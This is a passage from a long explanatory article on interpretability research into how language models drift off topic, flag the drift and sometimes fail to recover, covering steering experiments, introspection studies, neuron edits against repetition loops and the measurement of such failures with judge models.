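The difference in success is more informative. About half of the restarts failed to improve the answer with the steering on, compared with about one in twenty with it off. The drifted text was present in both cases, so the steering is the likely reason so many corrections failed. In the invented odds used earlier for the egg reply, four flags in ten failed because of the drifted text alone, which is far too high for this model and these questions.

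The egg reply may be a harder case, because hens are related to eggs and a lamp in a coop is less absurd than calculating probability by leaning forward. A second attempt also easily counts as an improvement when the first deserves a score near zero. Still, if a chatbot flags an obvious digression and goes straight back to it, these results suggest that the return is more likely due to a cause that is still active than to the digression simply being there in the reply.

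Between 86.5% and 93% of the prefilled replies, depending on the length of the off-topic passage, went on without explicitly admitting the digression. Some of these may have returned to the question silently and others may have rambled to the end, but the figures don't distinguish them because the judge counted only explicit restarts. Restarts didn't become rarer as the passage got longer, as one would expect them to if each additional sentence only strengthened the pull to continue. A longer digression may also be easier to recognise, and the two effects could cancel out.

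Other steering experiments suggest that the effect of a push can last after the push stops. In *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, steering only the early tokens of a reply preserved the effect and caused fewer collapses. Finlayson and colleagues got a model to refuse a harmless request by steering a single token position. Both studies steered the model's behaviour rather than its topic. If their results also hold for topic, a brief disturbance could start a digression that the text itself then sustains. The 95% success rate would then apply only to the minority of such replies in which the model starts over.

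### Could the model also sense the push?

The text alone can trigger a flag, but a model might also detect changes in its own activations. Researchers have tested this by injecting a concept into a model's activations and asking the model whether it notices anything. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this with the same Llama-3.3-70B, among other models. It injected the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, and found signs that the model could detect the injection afterwards. Accuracy was 75.2% when the prompt contained no background material. It dropped to 37.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that models can introspect, although the same kind of information had helped another model.

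*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice injected "thoughts". Its main experiment counts a report as a success only if the model detects the thought before writing about it. Otherwise, the injection could make the model write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. None of the restarts in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment could pass that test, because a restart comes after a first attempt. The large Llama may have some sense of the push, but it wouldn't need that sense to restart.

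Detecting the steering might not help a model much anyway. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report when they were being steered. The best model detected the steering 95.5% of the time, but the five models tested on factual questions were steered to a wrong answer more often after the training than before it.

### How much on-topic text helps

Once a model has restarted and written a sentence or two about the question, that text should make further on-topic text more likely. This effect alone may be enough to keep a second attempt going under steering. McKenzie and colleagues tested the idea on 447 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B had caught itself going off topic. They compared the text after the restart with two kinds of steered continuation, and a judge scored each for relevance to the question.

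| Scored text, all written under steering | Mean score |
|---|---|
| A reply with nothing in front of it | 8.7 |
| A continuation of a clean, on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| What the model had written after its own restart | 54.5 |

The model had written the clean passage without steering, and the researchers matched its length to the text after the restart. The clean passage raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 points for the natural second attempts. The researchers infer that recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the quality of a second attempt.

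In the middle row, the reply contained only a good beginning and no drift, yet the continuation still averaged only 30 out of 100. Deleting the drifted sentences from a reply would not fix it while such a push continues, because the model would soon drift again. This result is consistent with the original cause sustaining the drift. The prefilling results also support that explanation, since removing the cause made restarts far more successful even with the drifted text still in place.

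McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the other half. An apology followed by "In reality, probability is a branch of mathematics" may be a stronger signal than an ordinary on-topic paragraph, because it makes explicit which subject to drop. The restart may also activate other parts of the network, such as the latents the researchers linked to self-correction. Or the model may use the disturbance as information about what to avoid.

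The gap may also arise because the comparison favours the restarts. The researchers define resistance as a restart that improves on the first attempt. If the 447 episodes meet that definition, their second attempts were selected for being good, while the continuations of the clean passages include both good and bad ones. Suppose that every steered continuation scores 90 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 30. Keeping only the continuations that beat a failed first attempt would raise the average to 90, even though restarting hadn't helped. Selection could therefore produce a gap even larger than the one observed.

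A fairer experiment would cut each reply just after the model flags that it has gone off topic, let the model continue from there many times under steering, and average all the results. McKenzie and colleagues didn't do this or test the same replies with the flag deleted. Their experiments therefore can't show whether the flag helps bring the reply back on topic or only appears when the model is about to return anyway.

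In their plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the model's reading of its own off-topic text often triggers the restart, but that ordinary continuation of text can't fully explain how it stays on topic afterwards. The evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger than the evidence for the second.

### One model and one layer

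Only one of the five models showed the effect to any real extent. It was the largest, but it also differed from the others in design and training, so we can't tell from this comparison whether size was the reason. All five date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. AE Studio, the company behind most of the work, says a grant from the UK AI Security Institute now supports further work, which Hodgeson says will include tests on more models.

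The researchers also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier in the network, at layer 33 of 80 (about 41% of the way through), compared with about 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Gemma models. They suspect that an earlier push leaves more of the network free to process and perhaps correct it. Finlayson and colleagues observed a gradual return to normal, which lends this some support. The choice of layer could therefore explain part of the difference between the models, but probably not all of it, because Gemma-2-27B was steered at 48% and still improved in under 1% of its replies.

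The sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B was trained on layer 50, but the researchers applied its directions at layer 33. Hodgeson reports that steering at layer 50 produced far less coherent replies. The researchers chose layer 33 because it gave better results and clearer examples of resistance, and they acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable outcomes could introduce bias. The 7.4% rate therefore comes from a setting picked partly because it showed the behaviour well. The Wikipedia directions came from activations at the steering layer itself, so the mismatch between the two layers doesn't explain the restarts.

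A constant push towards a random topic is also an unusual reason for a chatbot to drift. It resembles Golden Gate Claude more than an ordinary conversation. In an ordinary conversation, whatever made the model mention hens may be gone by the next sentence. The prefilled replies are closer to that situation, but their digressions also began under steering. An experiment on ordinary drift would have to start from replies in which the model went off topic without steering.

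## What has been found inside the network

McKenzie and colleagues also recorded latents in Llama-3.3-70B while it drifted and restarted, and then switched some of them off. If the model flags drift less often with a latent switched off, that latent must contribute to the flags. The recordings alone can't show this, because a latent that is active whenever a reply goes off topic might be responding to something else in the off-topic text.

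### The latents linked to restarts

To find candidates, McKenzie and colleagues took one unsteered reply to each of their 38 questions and shuffled the replies among the questions, so that a question about coffee might be paired with instructions for ironing. A search tool from Goodfire, the company that trained the sparse autoencoder, identified 26 latents whose activity differed between the matched and shuffled pairs.

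The researchers then looked at 146 steered replies in which the model had corrected itself. On average, the 26 latents were 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of these replies as in 50 replies that were right the first time, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. The researchers suggest that the network was still representing the effect of the steering.

These ratios are only correlations, and they don't show that the latents are specific to flagging. The 50 comparison replies had neither drift nor a flag, so the latents may be more active during drift whether or not the model flags it. Replies that drifted without a flag would be a better comparison.

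The researchers chose a second group of latents, the *backtracking latents*, by searching the labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". These latents had low activity during the drift, became more active as the flag approached, and peaked shortly after it began. This difference in timing from the first group suggests that detecting drift and flagging it show up as different activity in the network. The early rise is expected, though, because the network has to make "Wait" probable before the software can pick it. The researchers don't report switching this group off, so we don't know whether it helps cause the flags.

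The researchers switched off the 26 latents by subtracting each one's contribution from the activations while the model wrote under steering. As a control, they did the same with random latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

| Latents switched off | Replies | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The 26 candidates | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
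| 26 random latents (three different sets) | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Restarts fell by a quarter, which is unlikely to be chance with nearly 5,000 replies in each group. First attempts scored about the same with the latents off (27.4 on average) as with them on (26.3), so the model had just as much to correct. The 26 latents therefore help cause restarts, although three quarters of the restarts still happened with them off.

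Switching off these latents made the model less likely to flag a problem, but about half of the restarts led to a better answer whether the latents were on or off. This is good evidence that flagging drift and recovering from it depend on at least partly different processes.

The researchers originally called these latents "off-topic detectors", but after feedback from reviewers they changed the name to "self-correction-associated latents", which doesn't specify what the latents detect. Only 14 of the 26 were clearly more active in the shuffled pairs, and eight were on average more active in the matched ones. The automatic labels don't suggest that the latents detect off-topic text either. The latent with the largest difference is labelled as relating to transitions in definitions of technical terms, and the next as relating to acknowledgments sections in academic writing. A latent labelled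 as expressing dismay or realising a mistake was about equally active in both kinds of pair.

A test on 20 new questions gave another reason for caution:

| Latents switched off | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| The 18 that were more active in shuffled pairs | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| The 8 that were more active in matched pairs | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| All 26 | 5.9% | 3.8% |

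Switching off the eight latents that prefer on-topic text reduced restarts at least as much as switching off the other 18, which shouldn't happen if the latents are off-topic detectors. The researchers suggest that the eight may regulate other parts of the process. The result could also be noise, because each row covers only about 240 replies. The drop from 5.0% to 3.8% means about 9 improved replies instead of 12. That is a 24% fall, below the 30% to 45% range the researchers give for this test. The new questions therefore offer only weak support for the main result.

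### A direction for whose turn it is

Tsui looked for the internal difference behind the blind spot in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each planted error, he recorded the activations at the error's last token in both versions of his test, then averaged the differences:

direction = average of (activations with the error in the model's reply − activations with the error in the user's message)

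The error is worded the same in the model's reply and in the user's message, so subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels most of its content. Suppose the activations were only two numbers. One error might give (5, 2) in the model's reply and (3, 2) in the user's message, while another gives (1, 7) and (−1, 7). The two errors have little in common, but the difference is (2, 0) for both. Tsui calls the average difference the *conversational-role direction*. He computed it separately for his three sets of errors, and from the middle layers onward the three directions were more similar than chance would explain.

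That resemblance is a correlation, so Tsui tested whether the direction affects correction. He put an error in the model's own reply and subtracted a multiple of the direction from the layer 13 activations at the error's last token. This moved the activations towards what they would have been if the user had made the error. He took the direction from the school maths errors and used it on all three sets. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer when he subtracted three times the direction.

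| Model and errors | Own reply, no steering | Own reply, steered | Own reply, random direction | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivial | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama, school maths | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama, harder maths | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, trivial | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Qwen, school maths | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen, harder maths | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 57.6% |

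Steering beat the random direction by more than chance would explain in every row except Qwen's trivial errors, where the original gap was small. Steering Llama the opposite way left it with almost no right answers. So the direction influences whether these models correct an error, but it accounts for only part of the blind spot, since steering closed 38% of the gap for Llama and 18% for Qwen on the school maths errors.

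Subtracting more of the direction didn't always help. Subtracting five times the direction raised Qwen's success on school maths to 60.8% but lowered Llama's success on trivial errors to 27.3%. Llama also sometimes wrote the marker that opens the assistant's turn before correcting the error, as if the text so far had been a message from the user. This fits the idea that the direction encodes whose turn it is, but it doesn't show that a model recognises its own writing, so Tsui limits his claim to conversational role.

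Adding the word "Wait" after an error also makes a correction more likely, apparently through a different mechanism. On the harder maths errors, it raised Llama's success from 2% to 19% and Qwen's from 14% to 44%. Tsui measured how far "Wait" moved the activations along the conversational-role direction, in the same units as his steering. The average shift was −0.09 for Llama and −0.01 for Qwen, compared with −3 in the table. Even a shift of −1 raised Llama's success on school maths only from 1.9% to 3.4%, so a shift of −0.09 can't explain the improvement.

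The two interventions also act at different points in the text. Steering changes the activations for the error itself, which a word added afterwards can't do, because these networks compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. "Wait" must therefore work through its own activations and those of later tokens. Tsui suggests that the model has learned from its training texts that people often reconsider after such a word. He hasn't found where in the network "Wait" has its effect, and he compared the two interventions only at layer 13, so "Wait" could still affect the role direction in later layers.

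Tsui tested only wrong answers, so we don't know whether the role direction affects a reply that has changed the subject. If the results carry over to drift, "Wait, I'm getting off track" could make the model more likely to reconsider while it still treats the sentences about hens as the assistant's own.

### Stopping repetition in Gemma 4

Editing a model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, is a more lasting intervention. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck when writing long lists of facts. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave 47 mostly correct names and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

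The researchers started with replies that had already gone into a loop. They switched off parts of each layer in turn and measured how this changed the probability of the repeated word. In three of the models, they then ranked individual *neurons*, which are single numbers that a layer computes and uses to update the activations. The fourth model, 26B, sends each token through a few of its many small subnetworks, called *experts*, so they ranked experts instead. Finally, they edited the most promising neurons and experts, then had the models write whole replies.

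The table shows the results for prompts and random seeds that the researchers hadn't used to choose the edits. Each model wrote 96 replies before the edit and 96 after it. Only some of the replies included thinking.

| Model | Edit | Loops before | Loops after | Better than all five random edits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reversed one neuron and strengthened another | 6 | 1 | Only with thinking off |
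| E4B | Switched off 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 26B | Switched off 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |
| 31B | Switched off 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | Only with thinking on |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, and for 31B with thinking on. With thinking off, 31B had no loops to remove. All the loops came from four prompts that reworded the original ones, so it isn't clear how well the edits would work on other tasks.

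The single neuron in the paper's title is in E2B. Reversing its effect removed all 13 loops from the 128 replies that the researchers used to choose the edit. But on the new replies, the number of loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit stopped 5 loops and started 3 others.

The edits caused no detectable loss on general tests of ability, but the two-neuron edit made E2B worse at finishing its lists. With thinking on, E2B ended 33 of 48 replies by itself, compared with 44 before the edit, and the rest ran to the length limit. Its lists also had about 13 fewer distinct items on average. A similar edit to another model, Qwen3.5-4B, removed the repetition from 111 replies, but 54 of them still ran to the limit.

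The edited neurons in E4B and 31B help sustain repetition, since changing their weights reduced looping. But they may not form a dedicated mechanism for it, because the neuron rankings varied widely between loops. For two loops from the same prompt, the lists of the top 100 neurons shared only about 10% of their entries in E4B and 20% in 31B.

In E2B, layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the repeated word, but the edits that worked were in layers 10 and 12. Editing the layers where a failure is easiest to see may therefore not be the best way to prevent it. This caution also applies to the seahorse emoji, since the logit lens can show what the late layers represent but not which change would stop the loop.

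When Lazaridis and colleagues let the models write 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two largest often got stuck in another way, which the researchers call *doom looping*. The 31B model spent thousands of tokens on the title of one episode of *The Wire*. At one point it flagged the repetition, writing "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly", but it carried on looping. The edits reduced word-for-word repetition in these long replies, but mostly replaced it with endless attempts at self-correction.

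The researchers suspect, but haven't proved, that the models don't know the fact they are trying to recall, and that no edit against repetition can supply it. They also tried switching off experts linked to self-correction in the 26B model. This stopped the exact repetition late in the replies but made the model fail on prompts it had previously handled well. The same experts may be needed for ordinary checking, so switching them off to remove useless corrections may also remove useful ones.

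### Can a model sense an injected concept?

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested whether two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, can detect a push from a steering direction. They told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials. They asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injected directions stood for 821 concepts.

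With no injection, neither model claimed to detect anything (30 trials for Qwen, 50 for Llama). With an injection at the most effective layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama did so in 32%. Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of replies, and Llama in at most 13%.

The wrong answers showed little sign of the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of those answers were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and then fall back on a common, concrete word.

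Two interventions support treating detection and naming as separate. The first prefilled the model's earlier turn with the concept word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Without an injection, the out-of-place word never led either model to report one, so the models weren't simply reacting to odd text.

In the second, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen still detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Many correct names therefore seem to come from the steering, which makes the concept word more likely while the model writes. Correct names also tended to appear later in the answer than wrong ones, which fits the idea that the steering needs time to overcome the default guess.

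The models' claims of detection aren't fully reliable either. With some injection settings, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model, which it couldn't sense, as in itself. Even at a setting where its reports about itself were clearly more frequent, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its reports of injected thoughts were more common than either, so they probably contain some real information, but an injection can also make a model agree to things that are plainly false.

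A model may also detect an injection and not report it. Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to trials in which the models had answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but they dropped in the late layers. Injections lowered these odds on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so the increase wasn't due to a general tendency to say yes. The finding is a correlation, because the researchers didn't change this signal to see whether the answer changed with it.

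An independent attempt on Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce Anthropic's original result failed. None of the 400 trials met its strict standard, which required the model to remain coherent and to both report the injection and name the concept before its own text could give the concept away. At low injection strengths the model wrote sensibly but never named the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish.

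This doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Llama could sometimes detect an injection, since they counted detection and naming separately. The injection point may also have mattered. The failed attempt injected concepts in the second half of the network, whereas Lederman and Mahowald got their best results for Llama from a much earlier layer. The attempt also covered only two concepts and used a compressed version of the model. Still, the failure makes it harder to assume that any large chatbot can accurately report what is happening inside it.

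If the egg reply had included "I keep talking about hens", the model would probably have got the word "hens" from the text, since models are poor at naming a concept they can detect only in their activations. A vaguer flag, such as "something is off", could in principle reflect a disturbance in the activations. But the models in these tests were told that an injection was possible and were asked about it directly, whereas a chatbot in the middle of a reply gets no such prompt. And if the hens came from one unlucky draw, there may be no disturbance to detect.

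## How often it happens in ordinary replies, and how it is counted

None of the studies closest to this question gives a rate for flag without recovery in released chatbots' replies to users. Anthropic's estimate for answer thrashing comes from training, and the steering rates come from models that were artificially pushed off topic. But researchers have measured parts of the pattern in text produced without steering or prefilling. They have counted restarts, uncorrected errors, changes of answer and loops, mostly in replies that were wrong or repetitive rather than off topic.

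### Counting the pattern

Suppose researchers read 10,000 ordinary replies and follow each one to its end. These figures are invented:

| What they count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that drift | 200 of 10,000 | 2% |
| Drifting replies that contain a flag | 50 of 200 | 25% |
| Flagged replies that recover | 20 of 50 | 40% |
| Flag without recovery | 30 of 10,000 | 0.3% |

The overall frequency is also the product of the rates of the steps that lead to it, 2% × 25% × 60%. Counts of whole cases, such as "30 in 10,000", are called *natural frequencies* and make it easier to see which replies a percentage refers to.

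A developer could describe several of these figures as the model's "self-correction rate". It might be the 25% of drifting replies with a flag, the 40% of flagged replies that recover, or the 10% of drifting replies that do both (20 of 200). None of these gives the frequency of the failure by itself. Here are three invented models that each drift in 200 replies:

| Model | Flagged | Flagged and recovered | Flagged without recovery |
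|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 180 |

All three models admit the drift and return to the topic in 10% of their drifting replies. But model A never admits the drift and then stays off topic, while model C does so in 90% of its drifting replies.

Judging whether flags help also requires counting recoveries among the 150 drifting replies without one. If 60 of them returned to the question, the recovery rate would be 40% with or without a flag, and there would be no sign that flags help. If only 15 did, the rate without a flag would be 10%, but the flag might not be the reason for the difference, because an obvious digression may be easier both to flag and to leave.

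Measuring rare events also requires large samples. With 30 cases in 10,000 replies, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 0.4%. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 replies would have a 37% chance of containing no cases.

### Easy questions without steering

McKenzie and colleagues also ran their 38 questions with the steering switched off, and their judge model found no restarts in 7,892 replies. If the replies were independent, the true rate would probably be below 0.04%, or about one in 2,600. But the replies all answer the same 38 questions, so this limit applies only to questions much like these. A rarer failure could also have been missed, since at a rate of one in 10,000 there is about a 45% chance of seeing none in this many replies.

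The models also had almost nothing to flag, since their first attempts scored 90.9 out of 100 on average. The zero mainly shows that these models answer simple how-to questions well. It can't show how often they would flag a digression or recover from one, because measuring either rate requires replies that have drifted. Researchers would be more likely to find such replies in long answers, or in answers to questions that are hard for the model.

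### Errors that models had left uncorrected

Tsui came closer to testing ordinary failures by collecting wrong answers that models had written themselves and never corrected. He put each error in the user's message and checked whether the model that had made it now reached the right answer. The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each test used 76 to 274 errors.

The models succeeded in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached the right answer for about 27 of its 274 errors (9.9%) from one collection of maths solutions. When Tsui left out the two sources with the hardest problems, the three models' rates on that collection rose to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

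These rates are far below the 88% average for planted errors in school maths. A model can't usefully flag an error that it can't recognise, so many natural errors probably go unflagged.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower limit on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch. A model might have that knowledge and still miss an error in the user's message. But some successes may be luck, because a model that tries a question again can get it right without noticing the mistake.

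The test can't show how often models correct themselves, because Tsui used only errors that were still uncorrected at the end of a reply. If a model made 1,000 errors and corrected 600 of them, only the other 400 could have been in his sample. The test also doesn't count flags.

### Long factual text that gets worse

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) studies *semantic drift*, in which a text becomes less relevant, coherent or truthful as it goes on. The term covers more than straying from the user's question, since a biography that stays on its subject but accumulates false claims also counts.

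They had Llama 2 70B write the opening of a Wikipedia article about each of 500 people. Software split the text into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. To measure whether the errors came late, the researchers tried every point at which a text could be divided in two and took the highest value of

(share of facts before the split that are correct + share of facts after the split that are wrong) ÷ 2

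In their example, 88% of the facts before the best split are correct and 78% of those after it are wrong, which gives a score of 0.83. A text with all its correct facts first would score 1. The average for Llama 2 70B was 0.78, and GPT-4 and several other models scored about the same.

That average is less impressive than it looks, because the formula always uses the split that gives the highest score. A text with 47 facts, 21 of them correct, is close to the study's averages. If its first fact is correct, a split after that fact puts 100% correct facts before it and 57% wrong facts after it, so the score is at least 0.78 whatever the order of the other facts. Spataru and colleagues report that requiring more facts on each side of the split changed the scores only slightly. They provide better evidence by comparing each text with random reorderings of its facts. In over 40% of the texts,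 errors came late more often than chance would explain.

If a text gets worse as it goes on, ending it sooner should make it more accurate. One method stopped Llama 2 70B as soon as the end-of-text token was among its ten most probable next tokens. The share of correct facts rose from 44.6% to 70.3%, but the average text shrank from 44 facts to 5 and lost four fifths of its correct ones. Another method had the model write several biographies of the same person and stopped when a sentence no longer agreed well with the other biographies. It achieved almost the same accuracy and kept 35% of the correct facts, but needed much more computation.

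The researchers also tried to bring the model back on course by letting it query a separate question-answering system while it wrote. This didn't improve accuracy overall, and it caused some real digressions, because after finishing a paragraph the model sometimes started a new one about the software calls it had been making.

These models are now old, and the researchers didn't count how often the models flagged that they had gone off topic. Their checks also counted both irrelevant and false facts as incorrect, so the results don't give a rate for off-topic text.

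### Second thoughts that don't change the answer

Reasoning models write far more second thoughts than ordinary chat models, so researchers have more to count. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 attempts at maths problems from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. A language model marked each place in the reasoning where an answer to the problem appeared. The researchers called the text between two successive answers a *reflection* and sorted reflections by what happened to the answer:

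| Earlier answer | Next answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | The model confirms a right answer |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | The model confirms an error |
| Wrong | Correct | The model corrects an error |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | The model changes its answer without correcting it |
| Correct | Wrong | The model loses the right answer |

More than 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

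The 2% is a share of all reflections, including the many that follow a right answer, so the share of errors corrected is higher. Suppose 800 of 1,000 reflections follow a right answer and 200 follow a wrong one. If 20 reflections correct an error, that is 2% of all reflections but 10% of those that follow a wrong answer. The second figure is a better measure of whether a model can recover.

A reflection doesn't have to admit a mistake either. "Let me check this another way" admits none, and a model that checks a right answer and keeps it hasn't failed. Cases in which the model admits an error but doesn't correct it would be in the two rows where a wrong answer leads to another wrong answer. To count them, researchers would have to separate the reflections in which the model says its answer is wrong from those in which it only checks.

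A study of larger changes comes closer to that count. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for shifts, places where a model switches method partway through, often after words such as "wait". They trained three small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and collected more than a million attempts at maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles aside to free a car. They used a judge model to label the shifts.

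Multiplying the share of attempts with a shift by the share of those that ended in a wrong answer gives the last column of this table:

| Model and task | Attempts with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift | Shift and wrong answer, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 10% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 33% | 14% | 2.3% |
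| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 66% | 28% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 46% | 28% | 3.6% |

Between 1% and 4% of attempts at maths problems included a change of course but still ended in a wrong answer. This is a rough parallel to flag without recovery for errors, but it isn't a rate for ordinary chatbots, because the models were small and were invited to reconsider. A shift in method and an admission of error also don't always occur together. The paper includes results for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but it gives conflicting shift rates for each.

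The overall shift rate, 6.31%, depends heavily on the choice of tasks, because about 70% of the shifts came from one puzzle, Rush Hour. Combining the tasks also makes shifts look more harmful than they are. For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that 2.57% of attempts with a shift were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one. But most of the attempts with a shift were at Rush Hour, where the model scored close to zero with or without a shift.

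On maths the gap is still large, but part of it arises because models shift more often on problems they find hard. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the smallest model's gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. Even the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because a model may change its method when the attempt is already failing, much as people often see a doctor because they are already ill. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to take attempts that have already gone wrong and check whether those with a shift end better than those without.

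### Loops

Repetition is the easiest of these failures to count, because software can find it without judging the content. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted a reply as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. They tested open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a maths contest for American high-school students, and collected 20 replies for each problem and setting.

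Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its replies. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it had learned from, looped in 4%. Loops were more common on harder problems. The smaller model looped in 51% of its replies to the hardest third of problems and 13% of its replies to the easiest third.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because most developers recommend a higher sampling temperature for their reasoning models, and at higher temperatures the loops largely disappeared. The small models still wrote much longer replies than QwQ-32B, which suggests that randomness helped them get out of loops without removing the cause.

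Pipis and colleagues suggest that a small model loops when it has learned how to repeat a step but not how to find the next one. Suppose the larger model takes the step that makes progress 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The small model can't distinguish the right step from four others, so it splits the 70% among all five, giving them 14% each. Restating the fact still has 30%, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, chooses it whenever the model reaches a similar point. The researchers proved this for a simplified learner and produced such loops in small networks trained on an artificial path-finding task.

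One of their examples looks more like the thrashing episodes. The small model had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that form a number divisible by 22. It made a mistake when testing for divisibility by 11, ran into a contradiction and started the analysis again. It then made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times. If restarting counts as flagging the error, the model flagged it without recovering. The researchers attribute such cases to a slight preference for certain steps, which returns each time the model faces a similar choice. If that is right, a model can really start again and still have no better chance of getting the answer right.

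Counting repeated strings detects only exact repetition. In another example, the model proved the same fact again and again in different words before it began to repeat itself exactly, and the count misses the rewordings. It also doesn't distinguish loops that contain "wait, that's wrong" from loops that don't.

### Where judge models go wrong

Nobody can read a million replies, so most of these counts depend on judge models. How much to trust a judge model depends on what it has to find.

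Finding an answer or an explicit restart is fairly easy. People who checked 426 answers marked by Kang and colleagues' software accepted 94% of them. For shifts on the maths problems, the judge's agreement with the majority of human readers was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

McKenzie and colleagues had four more judge models, from OpenAI, Alibaba, Anthropic and Google, regrade 1,000 of the replies in their study. Any two judges agreed on whether a reply contained a restart in 90% to 96% of cases. When both found one, they agreed equally often on whether the answer had improved. All five judges found the most restarts in replies from Llama-3.3-70B.

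That sample deliberately included every reply in which the original judge had found a restart. Flags would be much rarer in ordinary text, so a small error rate would matter more. Suppose a judge finds 95% of the 50 flagged replies in the invented sample of 10,000, but also wrongly reports a flag in 1% of the other 9,950. It would report about 48 real flags and 100 false ones. The unsteered baseline is somewhat reassuring, because the original judge reported no false restarts in 7,892 replies. But nearly all of those replies were good, and a judge may make more mistakes with confused ones. To check the judge, people could read every reply in which it reports a flag and a random sample of the rest.

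The researchers in the steering experiments also told the judges which topic they had injected, so a judge reading an answer about probability knew to look for body positions. A judge reading an ordinary reply, such as the egg reply, wouldn't have that help and would have to decide for itself whether the sentences about hens were a digression or useful background.

Recovery without an explicit restart is much harder to judge. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that scored replies from 0 to 10 on how far they moved from off-topic to on-topic text, whether or not the model said so. One person then scored 40 of the replies without seeing the judge's scores. Replies that the judge had scored 8 or higher averaged only 3.3 from the human reader. The judge was more accurate on replies with no recovery, where it averaged 0.3 and the reader averaged 1.4. The researchers decided not to use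 this judge for any of their measurements.

They found three kinds of error among the high scores. The judge gave credit for recovery to replies that had never left the topic, replies written entirely in a language other than English, and replies in which a mild trace of the injected topic continued to the end.

The first error would inflate the number of silent recoveries and make flags look less useful by comparison. The third would hide the pattern itself. A judge making it might count a recovery when the model flagged its digression and returned to boiling eggs but kept mentioning the hens.

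## What reduces it

A remedy can make a model flag its drift more often, or make it more likely to return to the question after a flag. In the invented sample of 10,000 replies, 200 drifted, 50 of those contained a flag, and 20 of the 50 recovered. If an instruction doubled the number of flags but the same share recovered, 40 flagged replies would recover and 60 would not. More users would get their answer, but flagging without recovery would be twice as common. A remedy that made recovery more likely after each flag would reduce it.

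### Asking the model to watch for drift

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues added one to each of their 38 questions, telling the model to stop and force itself back on track if it noticed it was going off topic. They then steered the model as before.

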